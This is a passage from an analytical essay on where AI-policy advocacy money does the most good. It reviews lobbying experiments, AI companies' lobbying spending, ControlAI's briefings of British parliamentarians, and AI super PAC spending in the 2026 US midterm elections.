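The best objection was that the project had profiled only institutions chosen mainly for their power, so it couldn't find out whether a less powerful one would have been better value. A critic suggested that the project could easily test this by adding a few obscure bodies, such as the small unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, and seeing how they compared. Moss said he would be surprised if the top ten's share fell below 55% after adding the other 36 institutions on the shortlist. This doesn't answer the objection, because those 36 were also shortlisted mostly for their power. But he also said his confidence that opportunities are so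 concentrated was moderately low.

The Effective Institutions Project also argued for starting with the powerful on the grounds that eight of the 13 institutions in its top-ten lists were among those its survey respondents named most often. But the survey asked only about power and influence, so we would expect this overlap if the lists also mostly measured power. The project's later survey, which again put the US federal government first, has the same limitation. The project advised readers to study the top institutions before trying to change them, and it expected that a good plan for a second- or third-tier institution would sometimes beat a harder one aimed at the top. That advice is sensible, and more cautious than the ranking alone would suggest.

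### When ordinary people are the better buy

Researchers who study how information spreads have far better data on influence than anyone has for AI policy. Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, tracked 1.6 million Twitter users over two months in 2009. The data covered 74 million posts in which a user shared a link they hadn't got from anyone they followed. The researchers traced each link through the followers who reposted it, those people's own followers, and so on, and measured a user's influence by how many people took part in the chains they started.

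Most links were never reposted. The average chain contained 1.14 people, including the person who started it, though a few links got thousands of reposts. The researchers then tried to predict each user's influence in the second month from their record in the first. Only the user's number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's earlier links improved the predictions. The model predicted the averages for groups of similar users almost exactly, but it explained only about a third of the variation between individuals, because most users with many followers and a good record still didn't start a large chain. Knowing how interesting people found a link didn't improve the predictions either.

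Bakshy and colleagues then asked whom a marketer should pay to post a link. They assumed that

**cost of a user = fixed cost + $0.01 × number of followers**

The fixed cost covers finding the user and getting them to agree. The least influential users had about 14 followers on average. The table compares the cost of one such user with the cost of an imaginary celebrity with 100,000 followers. The last column gives the study's result.

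| Fixed cost | User with 14 followers | User with 100,000 followers | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.14 | $1,000 | The least influential users |
| $100 | $100.14 | $1,100 | Users of roughly average influence |
| $1,000 | $1,000.14 | $2,000 | The most influential users |

With no fixed cost, the least influential users provided over 15 times as much influence per dollar as the most influential. As the fixed cost rises, the ratio of the celebrity's cost to the ordinary user's falls from about 7,000 to 2.

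The researchers didn't pay anyone to post links, and a link may spread differently when someone is paid to post it. They took the price per follower from news reports about sponsored tweets and tried a wide range of fixed costs because nobody knew the real figure. They described their conclusions as hypotheses for experiments to test.

Influencing AI policy usually takes a lot of preparation, however important the target is. Learning how a committee works and who matters on it, for example, takes months. This favours influential targets. But access also gets harder as influence rises, probably much harder at the top, where every AI company wants a meeting with the same few people. The best targets may therefore be officials with moderate influence, who are important enough to justify months of preparation but can still be reached directly.

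### When well-connected people matter

Another reason to target a prominent person is that others may copy them. A senator who knows everyone might spread an idea through the whole of Congress. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising*, used computer simulations to test when this works. At each step, a person who hadn't yet adopted an idea did so with a probability of

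**α + β × the share of their contacts who have already adopted it**

Here α is the strength of outside influences, such as advertising and news, and β is the strength of personal influence. The researchers started the idea with either the most central person in the network or someone chosen at random.

When there was no outside influence (α was zero), the central person had a large advantage. In an artificial network of 1,000 people, an idea that started with them reached half the network more than twice as fast. In networks built from real emails, including Enron's, the advantage was roughly tenfold. But the advantage fell sharply with any outside influence, and had almost disappeared once α was a few per cent of the highest level tested. Even weak advertising persuades a few people in different parts of the network, and each becomes a new starting point for the idea.

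Fisher had recently taken a job at Facebook, which makes its money from advertising, but had essentially finished the research before interviewing there. The simulation also assumes that people either adopt an idea or don't. A senator deciding how to vote on a complicated bill may care much more about a trusted colleague's opinion than about a news story.

Still, AI is in the news every day, so α is well above zero. Winning over the best-connected senator probably does little to spread the general idea that companies should test models before release, because other senators will hear about it anyway. Central people should matter more when information stays inside a group. Rossman and Fisher give the examples of sexually transmitted diseases and secret organisations whose members know only a few others. The closed working groups that write European AI standards are much less secretive, but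 an outsider still has to learn from a participant which sentence is in dispute.

### Why a signature isn't a repost

These findings don't transfer easily to decisions by governments and companies. Thousands of ordinary Twitter users can together match a celebrity because their reposts add up, but legal authority doesn't add up in this way. In September 2024, thousands of Californians could ask Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, but only he could sign it. Votes in a legislature do add up, but winning over ten more legislators doesn't pass a bill if it is still one vote short of a majority.

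There are also too few powerful actors for averages to help much. Bakshy and colleagues recommended targeting many people at once because individual results were so unpredictable. The users they studied had posted an average of 46 links each, which gave the researchers a record to work from. A president may decide only once whether to support a licensing law, so there may be no similar record, and lobbyists can't spread their risk across many presidents.

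Sharing a link is also free, and it doesn't show that the person believes the content or would act on it. A company that delays a model gives up revenue and may face pressure from competitors, investors and staff to release it. Twitter users had no such incentives against sharing. The study is a better guide to decisions that many people make separately, such as whether to write to a legislator or apply for a job in AI safety.

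### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, 30 units of value depend on a head of government's upcoming decision about AI, and 2 units depend on a standards committee's. Nobody else is trying to change either decision.

| | Head of government | Standards committee |
|---|---|---|
| Value at stake | 30 units | 2 units |
| Cost of the campaign | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Rise in the chance of the better decision | 1 percentage point | 10 percentage points |
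| Expected benefit | 0.3 units | 0.2 units |
| Benefit per $1 million | 0.03 units | 1 unit |

The head of government's decision matters 15 times as much, but the committee is about 33 times better value. If the other numbers stay the same, the head of government becomes the better buy only when the $10 million raises the chance of the better decision by more than x, where

**30x ÷ 10 = 1, so x ≈ 33 percentage points**

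Few lobbyists would promise a shift that large, and experiments on legislators can help show what is realistic. The value at stake is harder to estimate. If the head of government's decision were worth 1,000 units instead of 30, the two campaigns would be equally good value even with a shift of only one point. People who agree completely about how lobbying works could therefore still choose different targets because they disagree about that value.

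The committee's advantage also runs out quickly as the budget grows. Even if someone could guarantee the better decision, only 2 units are at stake, and each extra expert probably achieves less than the one before. Suppose every further $200,000 has half the effect of the last, so that the second raises the chance by 5 points and the third by 2.5. The sixth would still provide 0.031 units per $1 million, slightly more than the head of government. The seventh would provide only 0.016. If spending less on the head of government reduces the effect in proportion, a funder with $10 million has these options:

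| How the funder spends $10 million | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| All on the head of government | 0.30 units |
| All on the committee | 0.40 units |
| $1.2 million on the committee, the rest on the head of government | 0.66 units |

A group with only $200,000 has a much easier choice. Spending it on the committee would yield 0.2 units, while spending it on the head of government would yield at most 0.006, because that sum may not pay for even one meeting.

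A large funder would do even better by finding more committees to target. Fifty campaigns as good as the first would also cost $10 million, and together they would be worth 10 units. But there may not be 50 committees where a campaign would be as cost-effective, and the funder could run out of suitable experts long before it ran out of money.

The committee's 2 units also depend on governments not overriding its decisions. The White House told NIST to remove subjects from its AI framework, and the EU postponed the law that its standards were supposed to support. If there is a 50% chance that a government will cancel the committee's decision, the campaign's expected value halves to 0.5 units per $1 million. That is still about 17 times the value per dollar of a campaign aimed at the head of government, but a funder who wants the standard to survive may end up lobbying the government too.

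## What lobbying and briefing achieve

The invented example assumed a campaign could raise the chance of a better decision by one or ten percentage points. Nobody has tested either figure on a real decision about AI, but several researchers have run experiments in which somebody contacts randomly chosen officials and the rest serve as a comparison.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the largest such experiment on AI policy. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, covering almost every state legislator in the country. Every email invited legislators to a webinar, and the rest of its content was assigned at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error,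 and others gave expert information with a fact sheet. The control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked through to more material or signed up for the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition. Schiff and Schiff report in their summary that legislators were more likely to engage in states that had not passed AI laws.

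Both percentages are relative to the control group, so the absolute effects are smaller than they sound. If 5% of control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would bring that to 6.7%, or one extra office for every 59 emails. The actual control-group rate was probably low too. When the same researchers emailed legislators a survey that December, only about 2% completed it (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *How New Issues Become Polarized*).

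An email costs almost nothing, so this is still a cheap way to get attention. But the experiment measured clicks, not votes. Part of the effect may come from the links, because a fact sheet or a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting to open than a think tank's home page.

### Four experiments with lobbyists

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested something closer to ordinary lobbying. Between 2016 and 2018, three lobbyists in two state legislatures gave randomly chosen legislators technical information about pending bills and budget items. All three lobbyists already had good relationships there and wanted the measures to pass.

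| Legislators in the experiment | What the lobbyist did | Measure of support | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 in a southeastern state | A veterans' advocate briefed some of them in person about veterans' bills | Cosponsoring the bill | None detected |
| 210 in a northeastern state | A college's lobbyist emailed a one-page report on a budget item | Tweeting support | None detected |
| 206 in the same state, a year later | The same lobbyist sent the report by email and post | Tweeting support | None detected |
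| 196 in the same state | The president of a trade association emailed about student aid | Tweeting support | Nobody in either group tweeted |

In the first three experiments, legislators the lobbyist targeted supported the measures 1 to 3 percentage points less often than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first experiment, a legislative staffer for the Veterans' Caucus also briefed some legislators, using the same information as the lobbyist, and raised support by about 4 points. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists and trust a nonpartisan colleague more.

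The difference between the staffer and the advocate is less certain than it looks. The researchers assigned the advocate 24 legislators and four bills for each, which gave him 96 chances to win a cosponsor. If 10% of those chances would have produced a cosponsor anyway, luck could move the result by about six points in either direction, so the advocate may have done as well as the staffer and the results might not show it. The staffer's effect is also uncertain, because the estimate was over ten points until the researchers adjusted for two popular bills that had come up too often in the staffer's briefings. The best evidence for the effect is an experiment from the year before, in which the same staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about five points.

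The college's lobbyist emailed all the legislators to ask for a tweet, and only some of them also got the report. The two experiments therefore show that a one-page report added nothing, but they don't show that contact from a lobbyist is useless. Few legislators tweeted, with support at 2.4% among those who never got the report and 1.2% among those who got it in both years.

Nine of the 16 veterans' bills became law by the end of the session, so the advocate could have told his donors that most of the bills he lobbied for had passed, even though his briefings made no visible difference. Similarly, an AI advocacy group's list of the laws it supported doesn't show that the group helped pass them.

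Camp and colleagues also describe two other researchers' experiments. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. Grose and colleagues (2022) had lobbyists meet legislators' staff about an education budget item. The meetings raised legislators' public support for the item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol.

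### Access for donors and evidence for mayors

Campaign donations make it easier to get a meeting. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a liberal campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but the group revealed this only to a random selection of the offices. The donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff 12.5% of the time when the office knew they had donated, and 2.4% of the time when it thought they were ordinary constituents.

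Those percentages represent only about 11 meetings, so the true increase could plausibly be anything from 2 to 19 points. The experiment also measured only access, so it didn't show whether the donors changed anyone's mind. For a small AI safety group, the result mostly helps to explain why asking to meet a senior politician so often leads to a meeting with a junior staffer.

The most encouraging result comes from Brazil, where Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini ran experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). They told a random group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. More than a year later, those mayors' municipalities were about 10 percentage points, or roughly a third, more likely to be sending such letters, though the margin of error was fairly wide. In a separate experiment, mayors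 were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs after learning them.

### Why the results differ

The officials in these experiments had to do very different things. Clicking on a link takes a few seconds and commits a legislator to nothing. A Brazilian mayor could order reminder letters without anyone else's vote, and the letters brought in money. Cosponsoring a bill means taking a public position, which may annoy someone. For example, business groups opposed one of the veterans' bills, which encouraged employers to give veterans a paid day off. Most laws that would restrict AI companies are much more like that bill than like a reminder letter.

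Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may do more earlier, while a bill is being drafted or amended in committee. Their lobbyists arrived when the text of the bills was largely final. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mainly do work for legislators who already agree with them. A group that helps a friendly senator write an incident-reporting clause may affect the law a great deal without changing any votes, and none of these experiments would have detected that effect.

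Information also has less effect on people who have already made up their minds. It may win over some legislators and put off others, which would leave the average unchanged. AI was a new subject for most state legislators in 2021. Jacobson and colleagues found that it has since become more partisan and lobbying on it better organised, so the same emails might well be less effective today.

Camp and colleagues give a more general reason to expect small effects. Party leaders, donors, journalists, constituents and lobbyists all try to influence the same legislator. They can't all have large, independent effects, so most attempts must fail most of the time.

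A realistic guess at Δp for one briefing on a contested bill seems to be zero to five percentage points. The shift can be larger when the official can act alone, has little to lose by acting, and faces no opposition.

### What decision makers say

Officials can also say what influences them, though they may not know or may not want to admit it. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, the 2025 questionnaire study by Mackenzie and colleagues, quotes a senator who relies on interest groups because no one person could master every issue. He asks each group who disagrees with it and why, and tells it that he will immediately discount its view if a major objection turns up that it didn't mention. An AI safety group that briefs him should therefore explain the case against its own bill before an AI company does.

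Respondents also said that large changes are easier after an outside shock. People's reasons for their choices weren't always the ones their sector would suggest. An executive at a large technology company reported making some choices for the social good, while an academic was weighing cost-effectiveness. Mackenzie and colleagues infer that advocates should find out what a particular person cares about instead of guessing from the job title.

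The sample of 12 respondents, all working in North America or Europe, is too small and mixed to support much more than this. The researchers wanted people with considerable power over how institutions use AI, but the ten they profile include a rabbi, a policymaker with minimal influence in their own organisation and a public servant who attends government meetings as an observer. Only two of the ten work in government. Almost everyone said outsiders could contact them, including the public servant, who declined to answer most of the questions for security reasons.

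In a larger survey, Jacobson and colleagues asked 129 state legislators to rank seven kinds of people by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. The two parties agreed more about academics, whom both put second on average for ethical and social questions. This is consistent with the staffer's success, since academics can also seem neutral. But only 2% of the legislators invited replied, and they were probably unusually interested in AI.

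### Does money win?

Experiments can show what one meeting does, but not what a company gets for spending millions of dollars on lobbying over several years. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009), the best-known attempt to find out, followed 98 randomly selected issues in Washington for up to four years. In most cases policy didn't change. The side that spent more on lobbying won about half the time, while the side with more senior allies in government won about three-quarters of the time.

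This doesn't show that money is useless, because rich and poor groups often lobbied on the same side, which makes the effect of money harder to see. Existing policy also reflects past lobbying, so a wealthy industry may be content to keep it as it is. For example, the US Congress has passed no AI licensing law, so companies that oppose one only need policy to stay the same, as it usually does in Washington.

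Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) explains why companies keep lobbying even if it rarely decides the outcome. Kang modelled lobbying on the federal energy bills of 2007–08 and estimated that spending had a very small effect on a bill's chance of passing, but that the average return was over 130% because the bills were worth so much to the companies.

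Suppose a law would save an AI company $1 billion, and the company spends $1 million lobbying for it. The company breaks even if the money raises the law's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points, and earns a 130% return if it raises the chance by 0.23 points. If 10% of legislators would support a bill anyway, an experiment would need over 500,000 observations to reliably detect a 0.23-point change in support. Camp and colleagues had just over 2,000, so their results are compatible with lobbying being an excellent investment.

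Kang's estimate depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody randomised the lobbying. The reasoning also applies to advocacy groups, but a company can fund more lobbying with the money it makes from a favourable law, while a group that prevents a disaster has to ask its donors for more.

### What AI companies spend

The table gives what some of the main companies spent on federal lobbying, in millions of dollars.

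| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet | 13.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The 2026 figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that in 2025 Amazon spent a further $17.9 million and Nvidia spent seven times as much as in 2024. The frontier AI companies still spend little on lobbying by comparison, but they are catching up. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms*.

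Spending stayed high into the autumn. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million between July and September, the most of any large technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) put the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for those three months, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's figures imply about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, more than the $4.4 million in the table, presumably because POGO counts some payments that Issue One leaves out.

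These totals cover everything a company lobbies about, including tax and privacy, so they overstate what it spends on AI policy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) instead counts what lobbying firms earned from work related to AI, which was almost $130 million in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI that year, or nearly seven for each member of Congress, though many of them also worked on other issues.

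None of this shows how much influence the companies bought. Anthropic's $1.97 million was its largest quarterly total. Its lobbyists worked on export controls, among other subjects, and met Commerce Department officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the same quarter, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two best models off the market. The order was lifted within weeks, and the lobbying may or may not have helped. Companies also lobby more when they are in trouble, so high spending can be a sign of weakness.

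### What a briefing costs

The best public record from an advocacy group is ControlAI's. In December 2024, the group began asking British parliamentarians to sign a statement saying that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calling on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and won 125 signatories, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About three full-time advisers did most of the work.

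That assessment discloses that its authors belong to a group ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. It gives staff numbers but not what the campaign spent, so any cost estimate has to start from staff time. Three people working for 16 months comes to about 1,000 working days, or roughly six days per meeting and eight per signatory.

If each adviser costs £70,000 a year, including taxes and office space, the campaign cost about £280,000, or £1,750 per meeting and £2,240 per signatory. Including the cost of ControlAI's whole staff would make both figures three to five times as high, although many of those people worked on publicity or in other countries.

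The assessment calls ControlAI's campaign one of the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British politics. The claim about speed looks right, but the one about efficiency is doubtful. The table compares ControlAI with three earlier campaigns, using the assessment's own figures for the staff who dealt with Parliament.

| Campaign | Signatories | Time taken | Staff days per signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
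| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 8 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 6–11 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 1 year | 9–14 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 21–43 |

ControlAI collected signatures much faster than Zero Hour but used about as much staff time for each one. Its subject was harder, because few British politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024, while Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour started. Staff time per signature is evidently a poor guide to a campaign's value, since Friends of the Earth's Big Ask used the most but got the law it wanted, the Climate Change Act of 2008.

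The £2,240 figure also doesn't account for people who would have signed without a briefing. ControlAI says 48.5% of the politicians who didn't already support it signed after a meeting. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI adviser Leticia García Martínez, put the rate at one in three during the first few months. At 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatories, so the other 47 or so must have signed by email or before their meeting began.

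ControlAI also had no control group, and politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. At a success rate of 48.5%, each new supporter costs about £3,600 in meetings. If briefings shifted opinion by only four percentage points, as the staffer did in Camp and colleagues' first experiment, the cost would be nearer £44,000. The lower figure may be about right for signatures, since few people sign a statement that nobody shows them. The higher one may be closer to the cost of getting a politician to vote differently.

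Some signatories also have little say over the law. Thirty-two of the 125 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the rest are in the House of Lords, which can delay most bills but not block them. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister or the prime minister's office, while AI companies and their allies had at least 530 with ministers over a similar period.

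The campaign has produced some activity in Parliament. The House of Lords has held two debates, and in March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which the House of Commons had not considered by early May. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour also count 21 public declarations by British lawmakers whom ControlAI had briefed. The whole campaign cost £280,000, or about £13,000 per declaration.

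Miotti and colleagues, who work at ControlAI, hope eventually to win an international ban on superintelligence. They put the chance at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, and say that these numbers are mostly gut feeling. By their estimate, ten times the budget would only triple the chance. They don't estimate how much 125 signatures add to the chance of a ban, which is the number that matters most.

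ControlAI could measure part of this quite cheaply. It expects that $50 million would let it brief every member of Congress within three to six months. If it briefed a random half of the 535 members first, it could compare how many in each half spoke publicly about the risk before the second half was briefed. If 5% would have spoken publicly without a briefing, the comparison would reliably detect an increase of about seven percentage points, which is far smaller than the effect ControlAI believes it has in Britain.

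## What election spending achieved in 2026

Donors who can't persuade legislators can try to replace them, and AI executives, investors and employees funded the first large test of this approach on AI policy in the 2026 US midterm elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so the results are evidence about whether the money won seats, but not yet about whether it changed any law.

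### The two networks

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants a national framework that would override stricter state laws on AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. In October, it began running ads through a third super PAC, Building the Future, for candidates who favour data centres.

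The total raised by Leading the Future is unclear. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the group announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. But Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks official filings, shows only $80.8 million for the super PACs. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

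Public First, which wants tighter regulation, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. It also has one super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Several Anthropic employees gave six-figure sums, including Jan Leike, the former head of OpenAI's disbanded safety team, who gave $400,000 (Citation Needed's *Public First* lists the donors). A related nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

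Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that the nonprofit can't use either donation to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Many journalists had assumed that it could. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction in the spring, after a reporter asked whether the first donation complied with the ban on political contributions from government contractors.

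The restriction may matter less than it sounds. A nonprofit of this kind usually has to keep its election spending below half of its total spending, so for each dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spends on educating the public, it can spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections.

### The strategy they copied from crypto

Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake raises a very large reserve early and makes sure politicians know about it. It rewards friends in both parties by spending fairly small sums on candidates who are likely to win anyway. It then spends heavily against a few opponents so that other politicians fear becoming the next target.

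The strategy looked very successful in 2024, but it is unclear how much of the credit Fairshake deserves. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto, lost his seat, and Fairshake claimed credit. The next year, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. However, Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years, and the new president was friendly to crypto.

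The ads in these campaigns seldom mention the industry that pays for them. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. A Think Big ad recommended Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", while another ad called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Voters who liked either ad weren't endorsing a national framework for AI.

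### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of that (42%) on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly.

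The side that wanted regulation therefore outspent its rival by about 60% and lost. This doesn't show that Leading the Future's ads were better, because Lasher was already the favourite and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, spent $10 million supporting him (Fortune, 2026). Counting Bloomberg's money, Bores's opponents outspent Public First. Sataua puts total outside spending at over $40 million, which made this the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

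It is also unclear what Leading the Future gained from the result. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and unlike Bores he supports a moratorium on data centres. According to an article on the website of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball wrote that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. In the basic ratio, S was small and possibly negative, because the network spent $8.1 million to help replace one supporter of AI regulation with another. The campaign makes much more sense as a warning to other politicians.

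### The results in November

After June, the networks spent much more cautiously. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash.

Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is probably part of the explanation, but an industry that wants friends in both parties also has a simpler reason to avoid close races. If it backs the losing candidate, it makes an enemy of the winner, who can then vote on legislation.

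The table shows how the two networks did in seven of the closest or most closely watched races. Some of the money was spent during the primaries.

| Race | Winner | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Annie Andrews (D) | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R), who lost | None |
| Montana 1st District | Sam Forstag (D) | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), who lost | None |
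| North Carolina 1st District | Don Davis (D) | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), who lost | None |
| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 for Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), who lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Shomari Figures (D) | None | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), who lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Manny Rutinel (D) | None | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), who lost |
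| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | None | $274,000 for Ricketts |

Of these races, only Florida's 25th District had the networks backing opposing candidates, and the network that spent less than a third as much as the other backed the winner. But party explains the results better than money does. Each network did well with the Democrats it backed and badly with the Republicans. Democrats won every race in the table except Nebraska's, where the Republican's main opponent was an independent, and they also won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

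Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina than on any other close general election race. Graham had taken her late brother Lindsey Graham's seat in July, and she said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website around the phrase. Another group told voters in an ad that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign", according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%.

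Graham might well have lost even without the AI money. Kansas also elected a Democratic senator in 2026, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 there. Donald Trump won Kansas by about 16 percentage points in 2024 and South Carolina by about 18, so a national swing large enough to flip Kansas could have come close to flipping South Carolina on its own.

By the end of the campaign, Leading the Future had spent $37.6 million on 50 races, little more than a third of the $100 million it had reportedly planned to spend. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that about $10 million of this went on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and that the group had just over $20 million left. Public First had spent $23.3 million on 14 races by 22 October. Smaller groups account for most of the rest of the $79 million. These figures exclude state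 elections, where both sides were also active, according to Jenkins (2026) in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

### Why win rates mislead

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed in primaries had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their elections. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all of them had won except Bores. These numbers come from a CNBC article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The two networks wanted different laws, and both won nearly everywhere mainly because they usually chose candidates who were going to win anyway.

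Fairshake's results show how much this matters. After the November elections, a spokesman said the candidates it backed had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, an independent researcher's analysis, separated the races by how close they were:

| Type of race | Fairshake's side won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
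| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Both | 84 of 92 | 91% |

Someone who spent nothing and picked the favourite in each of the first 74 races would have got all of them right. If they had then tossed a coin for each of the other 18, they would have expected nine wins, one fewer than Fairshake got, and would have had about a 41% chance of matching or beating Fairshake. The comparison is imperfect because Fairshake may have backed candidates who were slightly behind, but the 92% almost entirely reflects how often it chose easy races.

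A count of races won also leaves out how much was spent on each. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it on the losing side. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

That one race also distorts the headlines about AI. White's earlier article, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), found that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the $74.7 million was crypto money in Ohio. AI groups spent too little in competitive races for their win rate to mean much.

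### Failure, backlash or deterrence

The simplest interpretation is that the spending failed. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, even though OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors. Earlier research makes this plausible for general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on how people vote in general elections, because most voters already know which party they support. Campaigns have more effect in primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose. That would support the networks' decision to spend most of their money before the summer, but the money didn't clearly decide the race they cared about most.

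Another reading is that the spending backfired. Bores, who has an obvious reason to think so, told Sledge that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article, says the same of the whole election. South Carolina offers better evidence, since Graham's opponents used her donors against her there, but she had also praised data centres herself. According to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day, so many people disliked them whether or not a super PAC had advertised nearby. The spending probably gave candidates a better way to attack opponents over AI, but it didn't create the hostility.

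The spending may also have influenced legislators who don't appear in data on races or donations. A legislator who sees what happened to Bores, for example, may quietly decide not to sponsor an AI bill. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told Fortune that these strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". White likewise thinks much of the crypto super PACs' influence in Congress comes from fear.

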